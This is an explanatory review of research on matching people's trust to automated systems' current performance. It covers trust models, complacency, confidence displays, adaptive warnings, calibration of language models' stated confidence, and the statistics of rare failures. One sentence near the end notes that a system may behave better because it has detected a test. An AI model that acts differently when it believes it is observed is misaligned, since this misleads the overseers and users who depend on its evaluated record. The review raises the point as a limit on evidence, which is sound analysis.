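People's reliance on a system followed its accuracy less closely than their trust did. In the 2019 experiment, for every 10 percentage points more accurate people thought the system was, they followed the light only about 5 points more often. In the last five trials, people who believed a system was right 21% to 30% of the time still followed it in 54% of cases. If their belief was correct, always doing the opposite would have made them right about three times in four.

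People also gave new systems the benefit of the doubt. Even those who gave a system the lowest possible trust rating followed it 80% of the time in the first five trials, but only 47% of the time in the last five. This looks a lot like provisional trust, but they risked little by following the system, because the money they won and lost was fictitious.

### The Beta model of human trust

Guo and Yang offer a model in which experience makes trust harder to change. In their version of the Beta estimate, a person's trust is

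T = α / (α + β),

where α and β begin at values that reflect the person's initial attitude. Each success adds a weight *w*ₛ to α, and each failure adds a weight *w*_f to β.

Suppose trust is α/(α + β), α and β both start at 5, each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 3 to β. Initial trust is 5/10, or 0.50. After 10 successes it is 15/20, or 0.75, and a failure then lowers it to 15/23, or 0.65, a loss of 0.10. After 90 successes trust is 95/100, or 0.95, and a failure lowers it to 95/103, or 0.92, a loss of 0.03. The failure adds 3 to β in both cases, but it lowers trust less after 90 successes because it is a smaller share of the total experience.

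Guo and Yang call this property stabilisation. If a system always succeeds with probability *r*, trust eventually settles at

r·wₛ / (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f).

If a person gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 3, their trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. With equal weights, it would settle at 0.90. More experience would not close this gap, because the person would keep giving failures three times the weight.

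Long experience can therefore make people less responsive to present performance. Suppose an update reduces the assistant's reliability to 60%. In the example, a user who had seen only 10 successes would need about six more tasks, on average, for her trust to fall to 0.60. A user who had seen 90 successes would need about 73, and until then she would overtrust the new version because her trust would mostly reflect the old one.

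Guo and Yang tested the model on the ratings of 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. An automated detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable helped them. People rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used each person's first 10 ratings, every tenth rating after that, the detector's results and the other participants' data to predict the remaining ratings. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model. Guo and Yang altered the older model to use only the detector's results, so the comparison may be a little unfair to it.

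*User Trust Dynamics* provides more direct evidence that trust gets harder to change. Yu and colleagues found that a failure late in a session lowered trust less than an early one, which they called the "inertia of trust". Failures in a row still lowered trust a lot. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by 0.17 after one failure, 0.32 after two and 0.58 after three. Gains levelled off, reaching about 0.20 after four successes in a row and 0.21 after five.

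Each system's reliability was constant in all these experiments. Someone who has seen 80 trials of an unchanging detector is right to adjust her trust only slightly after one more failure, so her steady trust doesn't show that she would miss a real decline. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes constant ability and needs testing on systems that improve. The model has no mechanism for discounting old experience, so it would predict slow adjustment even for a user who knew about an update and chose to judge the system afresh.

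### People whose trust does not follow performance

Some people's trust hardly follows performance, though this doesn't show in averages. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" changed theirs erratically, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types among 130 people who used a less reliable detector (62% to 70%). They classified 91 people as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators. On average, the model fitted best when failures had more weight than successes (2.57 against 1.64). But that difference came largely from the disbelievers, for whom failures had a weight of 6.48 and successes 0.43. Among the Bayesian decision makers,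 successes had slightly more weight than failures (2.21 against 1.88).

The disbelievers' total scores were about 11% lower than those of the Bayesian decision makers. They had to switch away from a steering task whenever they wanted to check the detector, and they checked it in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. They steered worse as a result and were not reliably better at finding threats. This was disuse of the automation, even though the detector was wrong about a third of the time.

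Chung and Yang also tried to predict people's types from personality and attitudes. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less benefit from autonomous systems. A decision tree using seven such characteristics identified the right type for 70% of a test group. Labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have been about as accurate, since 70% of all participants were of that type, but it would never have identified a disbeliever.

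### When reliability improves or gets worse

An online experiment tested whether people's trust follows changes in an automated aid's reliability. In it, 98 people judged whether pictures made of blue and orange squares were mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from the aid. The aid's reliability changed every 50 trials, rising in steps from 50% to 100% for 53 people and falling from 100% to 50% for the other 45. The researchers told everyone that the aid's accuracy might vary, but not how.

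Trust started high in the second group and fell as the aid got worse, as the rule on present performance would require. But trust also fell in the first group, whose aid was improving. In a follow-up experiment, the aid started at 70% and rose to 100%, and trust increased. The researchers concluded that trust is hard to recover once people have used a system with low reliability, and advised people to start using automation only when it is reliable enough.

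Someone who gives a new system provisional trust and tries it too early may form a low opinion that later improvements do not correct. However, the participants never learned whether the aid's answers were right. They saw each picture for 1.2 seconds, and the two colours were split 51 to 49, so they often could not tell for themselves. Some of the people whose trust stayed low may not have noticed the improvement. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines the role of feedback in experiments where the automation's reliability changes.

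Trust can also be slow to recover when people can see for themselves that a system is working again. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), Liu, Akash and colleagues showed people recordings of a simulated automated car crossing ten intersections. The car usually slowed smoothly from more than 60 metres away, but sometimes braked hard within 25 metres of the line. Viewers rated their trust after each intersection and could press a key if they would have taken over. The researchers analysed the ratings of 138 people who had seen some late braking followed by normal driving.

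Trust rose while the car drove smoothly, dropped sharply the first time it braked late, and then rose again more slowly than before. Later instances of late braking had less effect than the first. Viewers classed as "confident" started with more trust, lost it more slowly and regained more of it than "skeptical" viewers. The slower recovery may be reasonable, because someone who has seen a car brake late once knows that it can happen again. But if a vendor has removed the fault, the same caution leads to undertrust. People who cancelled their Claude Code subscriptions in April 2026 may have undertrusted it in this way, although they could also have doubted that the fixes would last.

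### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Users often hear how accurate a system is before they see it work. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how stated accuracy and observed accuracy affect trust. In large online experiments, people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a machine-learning model. The researchers told them how accurate the model had been on earlier data and varied how accurate it was on the dates in the experiment. They measured trust by asking people about it and by recording how often people changed their predictions to match the model's.

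Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on what they had observed. People therefore did not judge the model by its present performance alone.

Giving some weight to a stated figure can be sensible. A figure from thousands of earlier cases is much more precise than a person's own impression after 20 predictions, if the new cases are similar. Relying on the figure is a mistake if the cases have since changed or if it came from a flawed test, as it did with some of the coding benchmarks.

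### Complacency

People can adjust their trust only to the performance they notice, and they look less carefully at systems they trust. Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted, rejected automation they distrusted, and monitored automation less the more they trusted it. Lee also found that operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. A long run of good results can therefore leave a user with less information about the next result. The Beta model omits this problem because it assumes the user sees every success and failure.

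In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants in a flight simulation had to steer, manage fuel and supervise an automated system that monitored the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Those with constant reliability noticed about a third of the system's failures, while those with changing reliability noticed about four fifths. When people had only the gauges to watch, they noticed most failures even if reliability was constant.

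The last result suggests that people missed failures mainly because they were attending to other work. That is not always a mistake. Someone with three tasks can't watch one of them constantly, and if the automation rarely fails, she may do well to check it only occasionally. To show that she was complacent, a researcher would have to work out how often she should have checked, given the harm a missed failure would do, and find that she checked less often.

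Even so, the experiment points to a serious difficulty in trusting a system on its present performance. A programmer whose assistant has worked well for months, and who has other things to do, is likely to be reading its code less closely when an update makes it worse. Her trust may then stay high because she hasn't seen the failures. Designers have tried to correct trust with displays and warnings.

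### Algorithm aversion

Noticing a system's mistakes can also make people's decisions worse. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do there. Participants could earn money for accuracy and had to choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. People who had first seen the model's forecasts and results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

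These participants were responding to the model's current performance, but they gave too little weight to the alternative, which was to rely on people, who made bigger mistakes. If the assistant gets 92% of routine changes right and the programmer gets 88% right by hand, each failure she sees is a reason to expect less of the assistant, but not a reason to go back to writing the changes herself. She has to keep a record of her own mistakes as well as the assistant's to decide which to rely on.

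People may find it difficult to match their trust to a system's current performance. In the 2019 glass-factory experiment by Yu and colleagues, participants judged the three most accurate systems fairly well but significantly overestimated their own success rate with them. Participants received feedback after every decision, so they had all the information they needed to estimate that rate correctly.

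The same person can show both complacency and algorithm aversion, though they look like opposites. She may stop watching a system that seems to work, miss several faults, and then reject it altogether when she notices an obvious one. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the model's mistakes directly, whereas participants in the flight simulation had to find the failures themselves while doing something else.

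### Developers and AI coding tools

The laboratory tasks were short and simple, and most gave people a clear result within seconds. Professional programmers rarely get such clear feedback. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how this affects their judgement in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

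Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated a 20% reduction. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The trial measured speed, so it does not show whether the developers also misjudged how often the code was correct. But it does show that people can use a tool without seeing how well it performs. A developer who finishes a task with AI cannot see how long the same task would have taken without it. METR could estimate the difference only because it had assigned the tasks at random.

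The slowdown may already be out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports on a later METR trial with newer tools. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% faster, although both estimates were uncertain enough to include a slowdown. METR warned that the figures were unreliable because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and these may have been the tasks where it helped most.

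The two trials illustrate how quickly a judgement about AI tools can go out of date. A company that rejected coding assistants because of the first result would have been relying on the record of early-2025 tools. Developers who were too optimistic in 2025 may have been closer to the truth about the tools of 2026, but only because the tools improved.

Claude Code normally asks for permission before it takes certain actions, but users can let it approve all its own actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, while more experienced users, with around 750 sessions, did so in over 40%.

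Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, complacency alone does not explain the increase in automatic approval.

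The data can't show whether these users' trust was well calibrated. People who had bad results may have stopped using Claude Code before they reached 750 sessions, leaving the more trusting users in the experienced group. Experienced users may also choose different tasks, or work in protected copies of their projects where mistakes do little harm. To judge calibration, researchers would need to compare approval rates with a measure of performance. For example, they could check whether experienced users went back to approving actions one at a time in March and April 2026, when Claude Code got worse, and how many sessions it took them.

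## Can displays and warnings keep trust matched to performance?

Displays and warnings can bring people's reliance closer to a system's current performance, as long as the information behind them is correct. The methods differ mainly in who gets the information and when. Wischnewski and colleagues call a method static if it gives every user the same information, and adaptive if it responds to signs that a user is relying on the system too much or too little. A gauge that always displays a system's confidence is static, even though its reading changes, while a warning that appears only when someone makes a doubtful choice is adaptive.

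### Live confidence displays

A user cannot judge from a system's average reliability whether to follow a particular piece of advice. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether continuously updated information works better. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with an automated aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw the aid's confidence level at each moment.

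The pilots with live information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working. However, Wischnewski and colleagues note that the aid's "neural net" was a cover story, so the experiment does not show that a real network could produce confidence information this useful.

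The programmer could use such a display to decide what to check. If her assistant displayed 97% beside a routine change and 70% beside a migration, she would check only the migration, since her threshold is 90%. If it displayed only an average of 95%, she would check neither.

Displays can also help people distinguish between parts of a system. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people supervised four drones with software that identified targets in pictures. For some people all four drones were always right, and for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. People who did not know the drones' accuracy checked the pictures about equally often in both cases. People who were told each drone's accuracy checked less overall, and checked the faulty drone more than the others.

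But the informed group also checked the three sound drones more often when the fourth was faulty than when all four were sound. Operators in the process-control experiments mentioned earlier kept their trust in similar controllers separate, but people evidently do not always do so. de Visser and colleagues report that accuracy information worked best when combined with training.

### Warnings that respond to the user's choices

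People who trust a system too much or too little often miss the evidence that would correct them. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, propose interrupting such people with a cue. Their method uses three probabilities:

- *P*_auto is the chance that the machine does the task correctly.
- *P*_man is the chance that the person does it correctly by hand.
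- *P*_trust is the person's own estimate of *P*_auto.

A program can't observe *P*_trust, but it can observe what the person chooses. If she uses the machine, the method assumes that she expects it to do better than she would. If she works by hand, it assumes the opposite. The program then compares her choice with the actual success rates:

overtrust: she uses the machine, but P_man > P_auto

undertrust: she works by hand, but P_auto > P_man.

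The program records each conflict and shows a cue if a conflict of the same kind also occurred in either of the previous two tasks. Suppose the programmer gets 88% of migrations right by hand and the updated assistant gets 60% right. The first migration she hands over will not trigger a cue, but a second one straight afterwards will.

Okamura and Yamada tested the method for overtrust with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, people chose whether to leave the inspection to the drone or check the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but its accuracy fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints. The screen always showed the drone's current reliability, and the instructions gave 75% as people's average success rate when inspecting by hand.

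Four groups received different cues when the program detected overtrust, and a fifth group received none. The table gives the results for the 116 people who completed at least 15 checkpoints.

| Cue | Inspected by hand in good weather | Inspected by hand in the storm | Correct in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
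| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The four groups given cues inspected significantly more by hand in the storm. The group without a cue did not, although the screen had gone dark and the indicator had dropped. Only the group shown the written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", inspected significantly more by hand than the group without a cue. That group was also significantly better at telling potholes from clear road, but the five groups' shares of correct answers did not differ reliably.

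People who inspected by hand in the storm were right about 86% of the time. If everyone was equally good at it, a group that inspected only by hand would have scored the same, so even the best cue produced less than half of the possible improvement over the group without one.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the cue changed people's trust, because Okamura and Yamada recorded choices and did not ask people how reliable they thought the drone was. Someone who reads that her choice might be a bad idea can switch to the other button without trusting the drone any less.

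The drone researchers think their result conflicts with earlier research favouring continuous displays, but McGuirl and Sarter compared pilots who had live information with pilots who did not, whereas every group in the drone experiment had the indicator. The drone results therefore show that the indicator was not enough, but not whether it helped.

A follow-up, *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), used the written message for both overtrust and undertrust. Seventy people completed 24 checkpoints, and the weather changed after every eight. When a storm came between two periods of good weather, people with cues inspected 19%, then 50%, then 22% of the pictures by hand. People without cues hardly changed, at 23%, 28% and 26%.

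When good weather came between two storms, the figures were 45%, 22% and 71% with cues, and 46%, 32% and 63% without. The second storm prompted a large change even in people without cues. They had completed 16 checkpoints by then, which may have been enough to learn how bad weather affected the drone. The cues seem to have helped most the first time conditions changed.

This method detects misplaced trust only when it leads to the wrong choice. Suppose the assistant gets 92% of routine changes right, the programmer gets 88% right by hand, and she expects 99% from the assistant. She overtrusts it by seven points, but handing over the work is still correct by the method's standard, so she gets no cue. She may still need one, because her overconfidence could lead her to skip necessary checks.

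The method can also give a cue when nothing is wrong, since people use machines to save time as well as to get better results. Okamura and Yamada suggest replacing the two success rates with expected utilities:

EU(x) = U_s(x)·P(x) + U_f(x)·(1 − P(x)),

where *x* is either the machine or the person, *P* is the chance of success, and *U*_s and *U*_f are the values of success and failure. Suppose a correct change is worth 10 units, a faulty one costs 10, and writing it by hand takes time worth 2. If the programmer is right 95% of the time, working by hand is worth 7 units on average. An assistant that is right 92% of the time is worth 8.4. The original rule would treat her use of the assistant as overtrust, but the revised rule would approve of it.

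### Estimating what a user believes

A choice reveals only which option a person expects to be better. Lebiere and colleagues go further and estimate how reliable the person thinks the machine is. They use a computer model of human memory that stores each experience as a set of cues, a choice and an outcome. Each memory has an activation,

A = log(Σ tⱼ^(−d)) + noise,

where *t*ⱼ is the time since the *j*th occasion on which the person had that experience, and *d* is a rate of decay, set at 0.5. Frequent and recent experiences are the most active. An occasion 100 seconds ago adds one tenth as much to the sum as an occasion one second ago.

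For a new task, the model gives most weight to active memories with similar cues and blends their outcomes into an expectation. If the researchers specify no cues, the model blends outcomes from experience in general, and they interpret the result as the user's overall belief about the machine's reliability.

The study compared the model with people who searched overhead images for a target. On each trial, a person could get a pointer from an automated assistant, which answered at once but was right only 70% of the time, or from a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. The display gave the age of the assistant's data, the number of sensors behind it, or both. People's average ratings of the assistant's reliability ranged from 74% to 82% across the displays, and the model's estimates ranged from 77% to 81%.

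Both were higher than the true figure of 70%, which could reasonably be explained by when people chose the assistant. The model chose the assistant more often when the display suggested that the assistant would be right, and on those trials the assistant was right 77% to 82% of the time. People who choose the same way will see the assistant perform better than its average.

A coding tool could run such a model in the background, without interrupting the programmer with questions. It would enter each result she had seen, estimate the success rate she now expected from the assistant, and warn her if that was far from the measured rate. Lebiere and colleagues suggest such a system but have tested the idea only in simulations.

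In one of those simulations, the assistant failed more often in the first third of the trials, and the model chose it less. Lebiere and colleagues say that the model's estimates of reliability fell too, but their published figures, 81% to 83%, are no lower than before. A tool that relied on those estimates would have missed the loss of trust. The model also reproduces averages, while individual people's ratings typically differed from the average by 11 to 15 percentage points.

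### Other methods and their results

Wischnewski and colleagues classify methods in three more ways. A method can be used before or after someone works with a system, as a training session is, or during use, as a confidence display is. It can describe the system's performance or explain how the system reached its answers. It can also produce warranted trust, which reflects what the system can do, or unwarranted trust. They count reputation and a humanlike appearance as sources of unwarranted trust, because neither makes a system more reliable.

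Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 papers and found mixed results. Live information about reliability or confidence often helped, although in some experiments it added to people's workload. Explanations helped less consistently. In one study, showing the system's confidence improved calibration, but explaining its individual predictions did not. In another, explanations helped only with unreliable systems. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that users have to work out what an explanation implies about performance, and not everyone can. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* recommends that a system give its confidence and, when that is low, the reasons.

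Some designers have tried to repair trust after a failure by having the system apologise or promise to do better. An apology doesn't help users unless it comes with a fix. In one study, apologies and promises made a system seem more honest and well-meaning but generally did not change people's view of its ability.

False information about a system's reliability may do little lasting harm, but only where people can see the system's results. In one experiment, people given wrong reliability figures soon disregarded them and relied on what they saw.

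An adaptive method can also change how the machine behaves. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, built an image classifier that requests help when it is likely to be wrong. One version estimated this from the probability that the classifier assigned to its chosen label, and the other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label would be correct. Both versions labelled 80% of images correctly, but in the first round of the experiment people reported about 34% more trust in the version with the second network.

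The extra trust may be warranted, since a classifier that prompts for help at the right moments is more useful. But higher trust is better calibrated only if trust was too low before, which the rating scale can't show. The round also had only eight participants, all recruited at the researchers' laboratory.

The rule for requesting help also has a weakness. The classifier initially sent a request when its confidence was below 50%. This threshold fell by five percentage points each time the person ignored a request and rose by five each time she stepped in without one. This makes sense if her decisions are good, but if she ignores requests because she overtrusts the classifier, she will receive fewer and fewer of them.

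### Updates that break users' expectations

All of these methods try to fit people's trust to the system. A developer can also design updates so that people's trust needs less correction. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short version of a paper by Bansal and colleagues, describes a user's trust as a mental model of which kinds of task the AI will get right and which it won't. People build this model over many interactions, and a good one greatly improves their results. An update can suddenly make the mental model wrong, even if the new version of the AI is more accurate.

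The programmer's log can illustrate how a more accurate assistant can leave her worse off until she adjusts her trust. The old assistant got 158 of 160 routine changes and 32 of 40 migrations right, so she learned to check only the migrations. If each check counts as a loss of 1 unit and each uncaught error as a loss of 10, she lost 40 units to checks and 20 to errors on those 200 tasks, or 60 in total. Suppose an update raises the assistant's overall accuracy from 95% to 98%, with 156 routine changes and all 40 migrations right. If she still checks only the migrations, she will lose 40 units to checks that find nothing and 40 to errors in routine changes, or 80 in total. Once she learns to stop checking migrations, her total loss will fall to 40.

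A developer can reduce this problem by training the new version to avoid mistakes on tasks that the old one got right. However, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) explain in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* that the more compatible a developer forces the new version to be with the old one, the more accuracy it loses. They adapted the training to individual users, which improved the trade-off by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users. For the programmer, this could mean preventing new mistakes in routine changes, which she doesn't check, and accepting them in migrations, which she checks.

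Compatibility also makes the old version's record more useful, because the new version succeeds on more of the tasks the old one handled well. A release note listing the kinds of task the assistant now does worse would help the programmer more than a higher overall score.

### How accurate is a language model's stated confidence?

A language model can give a confidence figure for almost any answer if the user asks. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in models trained on human feedback, this stated confidence can be more reliable than the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. Users can also get it when they have no access to those probabilities.

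The most common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives 50 with 60% confidence and gets 35 right. The gap is 10 points in each group, so the error is 0.10, even though the model's average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%.

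A model can have no calibration error and still have poor resolution, for example if it is right 75% of the time and states 75% confidence in every answer.

The Brier score takes both problems into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 70% of the time but always states 95% confidence scores 0.27. Stating 50% every time would lower its score to 0.25, and stating 70% would lower it to 0.21.

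ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare the stated confidence of 15 leading language models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. A user therefore can't assume that a more accurate model, or a more accurate update of the same one, will also be better at indicating when it is wrong.

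Stated confidence can still help rank answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and give a probability for each. After excluding 13 problems, they asked it to solve the rest. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that for a randomly chosen solved problem and a randomly chosen failed one, there is a 71% chance that it had given the solved one the higher probability.

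This measure depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving all of them would not change it. A good ranking is enough if the programmer has time to check only 10 of today's 50 changes, because she can start with the ones most likely to be wrong. But if she wants to check every change with less than a 90% chance of being right, the probabilities themselves have to be accurate.

A user can correct an assistant's stated confidence with her own data. If she has checked 40 tasks on which the assistant stated 95% confidence, and 32 were right, she should read its "95%" as about 80%. Researchers call a systematic form of this histogram binning. The correction applies to the version of the assistant that produced the data, so she may need a new one after an update.

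### Where the estimate of performance comes from

All these methods need a current estimate of how well the system performs. In the drone experiments, the researchers set the reliability themselves, and Warmsley and colleagues used images with known labels. Outside the laboratory, that estimate is often missing. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* describes a study that had no measure of system performance and asked users to judge whether their own trust matched the system's ability. Such answers can't reveal overtrust in people who are unaware of it.

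An adaptive warning can do harm if it relies on an outdated estimate of performance. Suppose a coding assistant's success rate has dropped from 95% to 60%, but the warning program still uses 95%. The programmer notices the failures and starts writing code by hand, which she gets right 88% of the time. The program classifies this as undertrust and displays a warning that her choice might not be a good idea. If she follows the warning and returns to the assistant, her success rate falls from 88% to 60%.

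Okamura and Yamada suggest calculating a machine's reliability from models of its sensors and algorithms. That may work for a camera in fog if the designers know how poor visibility affects the camera. Users of hosted language models have no such calculation, and the vendor may not know what an update has changed.

Her company could instead keep a private set of tasks with known answers and run them again after every update. On 50 tasks, an assistant with a 95% success rate should get about 47 or 48 right, and one with a 60% rate should get about 30, so a single run would reveal a drop that large. The test could still miss a drop of a few points, or any fault that affects only kinds of work the set doesn't include.

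## When does present performance mislead?

A company that reruns 50 known tasks after every update will notice if its coding assistant has become much worse, but it will learn almost nothing about a fault that wipes a database once in 10,000 migrations. Recent results can also mislead when a seller is honest only until cheating becomes profitable, when a system behaves better because it has detected a test, and when nobody can tell good work from bad. A longer history helps with some of these problems, but often less than expected.

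### Rare failures

Suppose the assistant fails on each task with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the rule of three: after *n* results without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

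After 100 clean tasks, the programmer can therefore rule out only failure rates above 3%. To show that the assistant fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, she would need about 30,000 clean tasks, which would take six years at 20 tasks a working day. If she goes by the last ten tasks alone, the failure rate could be as high as 26% even if all ten were clean.

Self-driving cars raise the same problem on a larger scale. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The study found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. That distance comes from dividing 3 by the 2013 death rate for American drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half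 years to cover it. One death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that developers would need hundreds of millions of test miles to show how reliable their cars were, and in some cases hundreds of billions. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety.

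Aircraft engineers had met this difficulty earlier. A common requirement for critical systems in civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program could conclude from a period of perfect running. If the program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

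t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance of no failure is one half. An observer who wants even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without a failure must first watch it run that long without one, which would take about 114,000 years. Similarly, by the Beta estimate, if the programmer's assistant has completed 100 clean tasks, the chance that the next 100 will all be clean is about one half.

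Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around this, because testers tend to meet the frequent faults first. In one test of a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, engineers had to run the software for 22 times the average time between failures it had reached by the fortieth failure, and 70 times the average it had reached by the 130th. The faults that remain can be extremely rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

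### Can a long record rule out rare failures?

These figures seem to support relying on history over present performance. Thirty thousand results are a long history, and a programmer who keeps only the latest few cannot establish a failure rate of one in 10,000.

But the same calculation makes old results hard to use once the system has changed. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini, who agrees with the RAND calculation's conclusion but says it assumes no change in the car's system or in how people use it. An update breaks that assumption even if it is meant to make the system safer. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how unreliable a bad fix can make a system, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long run without failures.

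Published safety data for driverless cars often pool miles across software versions. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) counts all of Waymo's driverless miles together, although the company changed its software during that period. Pooling is reasonable if successive versions are about equally safe, but the total cannot show that they are. Suppose a fleet has driven 300 million miles without a death, with 10 million miles on each of 30 software releases. The total rules out an average death rate above 1 per 100 million miles, but judged only on its own 10 million miles, the current release could have a rate of 30 per 100 million.

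To give more weight to miles driven on earlier releases, the company needs grounds for thinking that the new release resembles them. Littlewood and Strigini accept experience with past products as evidence when the products are very similar, but they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Even a perfect history of releases is limited evidence. If a vendor's last 20 updates all met a very strict standard, the next one still has a 1 in 22 chance of missing it, according to the Beta estimate.

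Long records of reliability can also end. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

A record of how the current version performs for many customers may be better evidence about rare failures. If 3,000 companies each give a new version of the assistant ten tasks on the day of its release, they will produce 30,000 results. No single company could learn much from its own ten, but the vendor could learn a lot from all of them, provided that customers notice failures and report them. The evidence is weaker if the companies' tasks are alike, since the fault may lie in a kind of task that none of them tried.

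Less serious failures can also provide evidence sooner. In 2013 there were about 77 injuries on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a release that drove 10 million miles at the human rate would have about eight. Within that distance, a company could learn whether injuries were much more common than they should be. But a low injury rate is good evidence about deaths only if the same faults cause both. A car might avoid nearly all minor collisions and still fail to recognise a lorry lying on its side.

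Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that cheap computing allows far more tests than were possible in 1993. With enough simulated tests, the main limits become the realism of the simulation and the accuracy of the test oracle (the program or person that decides if each output is correct). If the oracle accepts one kind of wrong output, a billion simulated tests will not reveal it. Meanwhile, reliability requirements have become stricter. The emergency protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and the one for a later British reactor design no more than once in a billion.

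When nobody can get enough evidence, Littlewood and Strigini see a choice between using the system with limited confidence in its safety, not using it, and setting a less strict requirement. They want people to discuss the last option openly as a question of acceptable risk, without overstating the technical evidence to justify it. The programmer can also make the failure less harmful. If the assistant works on a copy of the database and the company keeps a backup, she loses an hour's work if it wipes a table. She no longer needs to know whether the assistant fails once in 10,000 migrations or once in 1,000, and her recent results may be enough.

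### Records that deter cheating

We have so far treated a record as evidence about a fixed failure rate, but it can also give someone a reason to perform well, because a bad result will lose them future business. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied reputations of this kind in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describing them as "motivators for good performance" rather than signals of skill.

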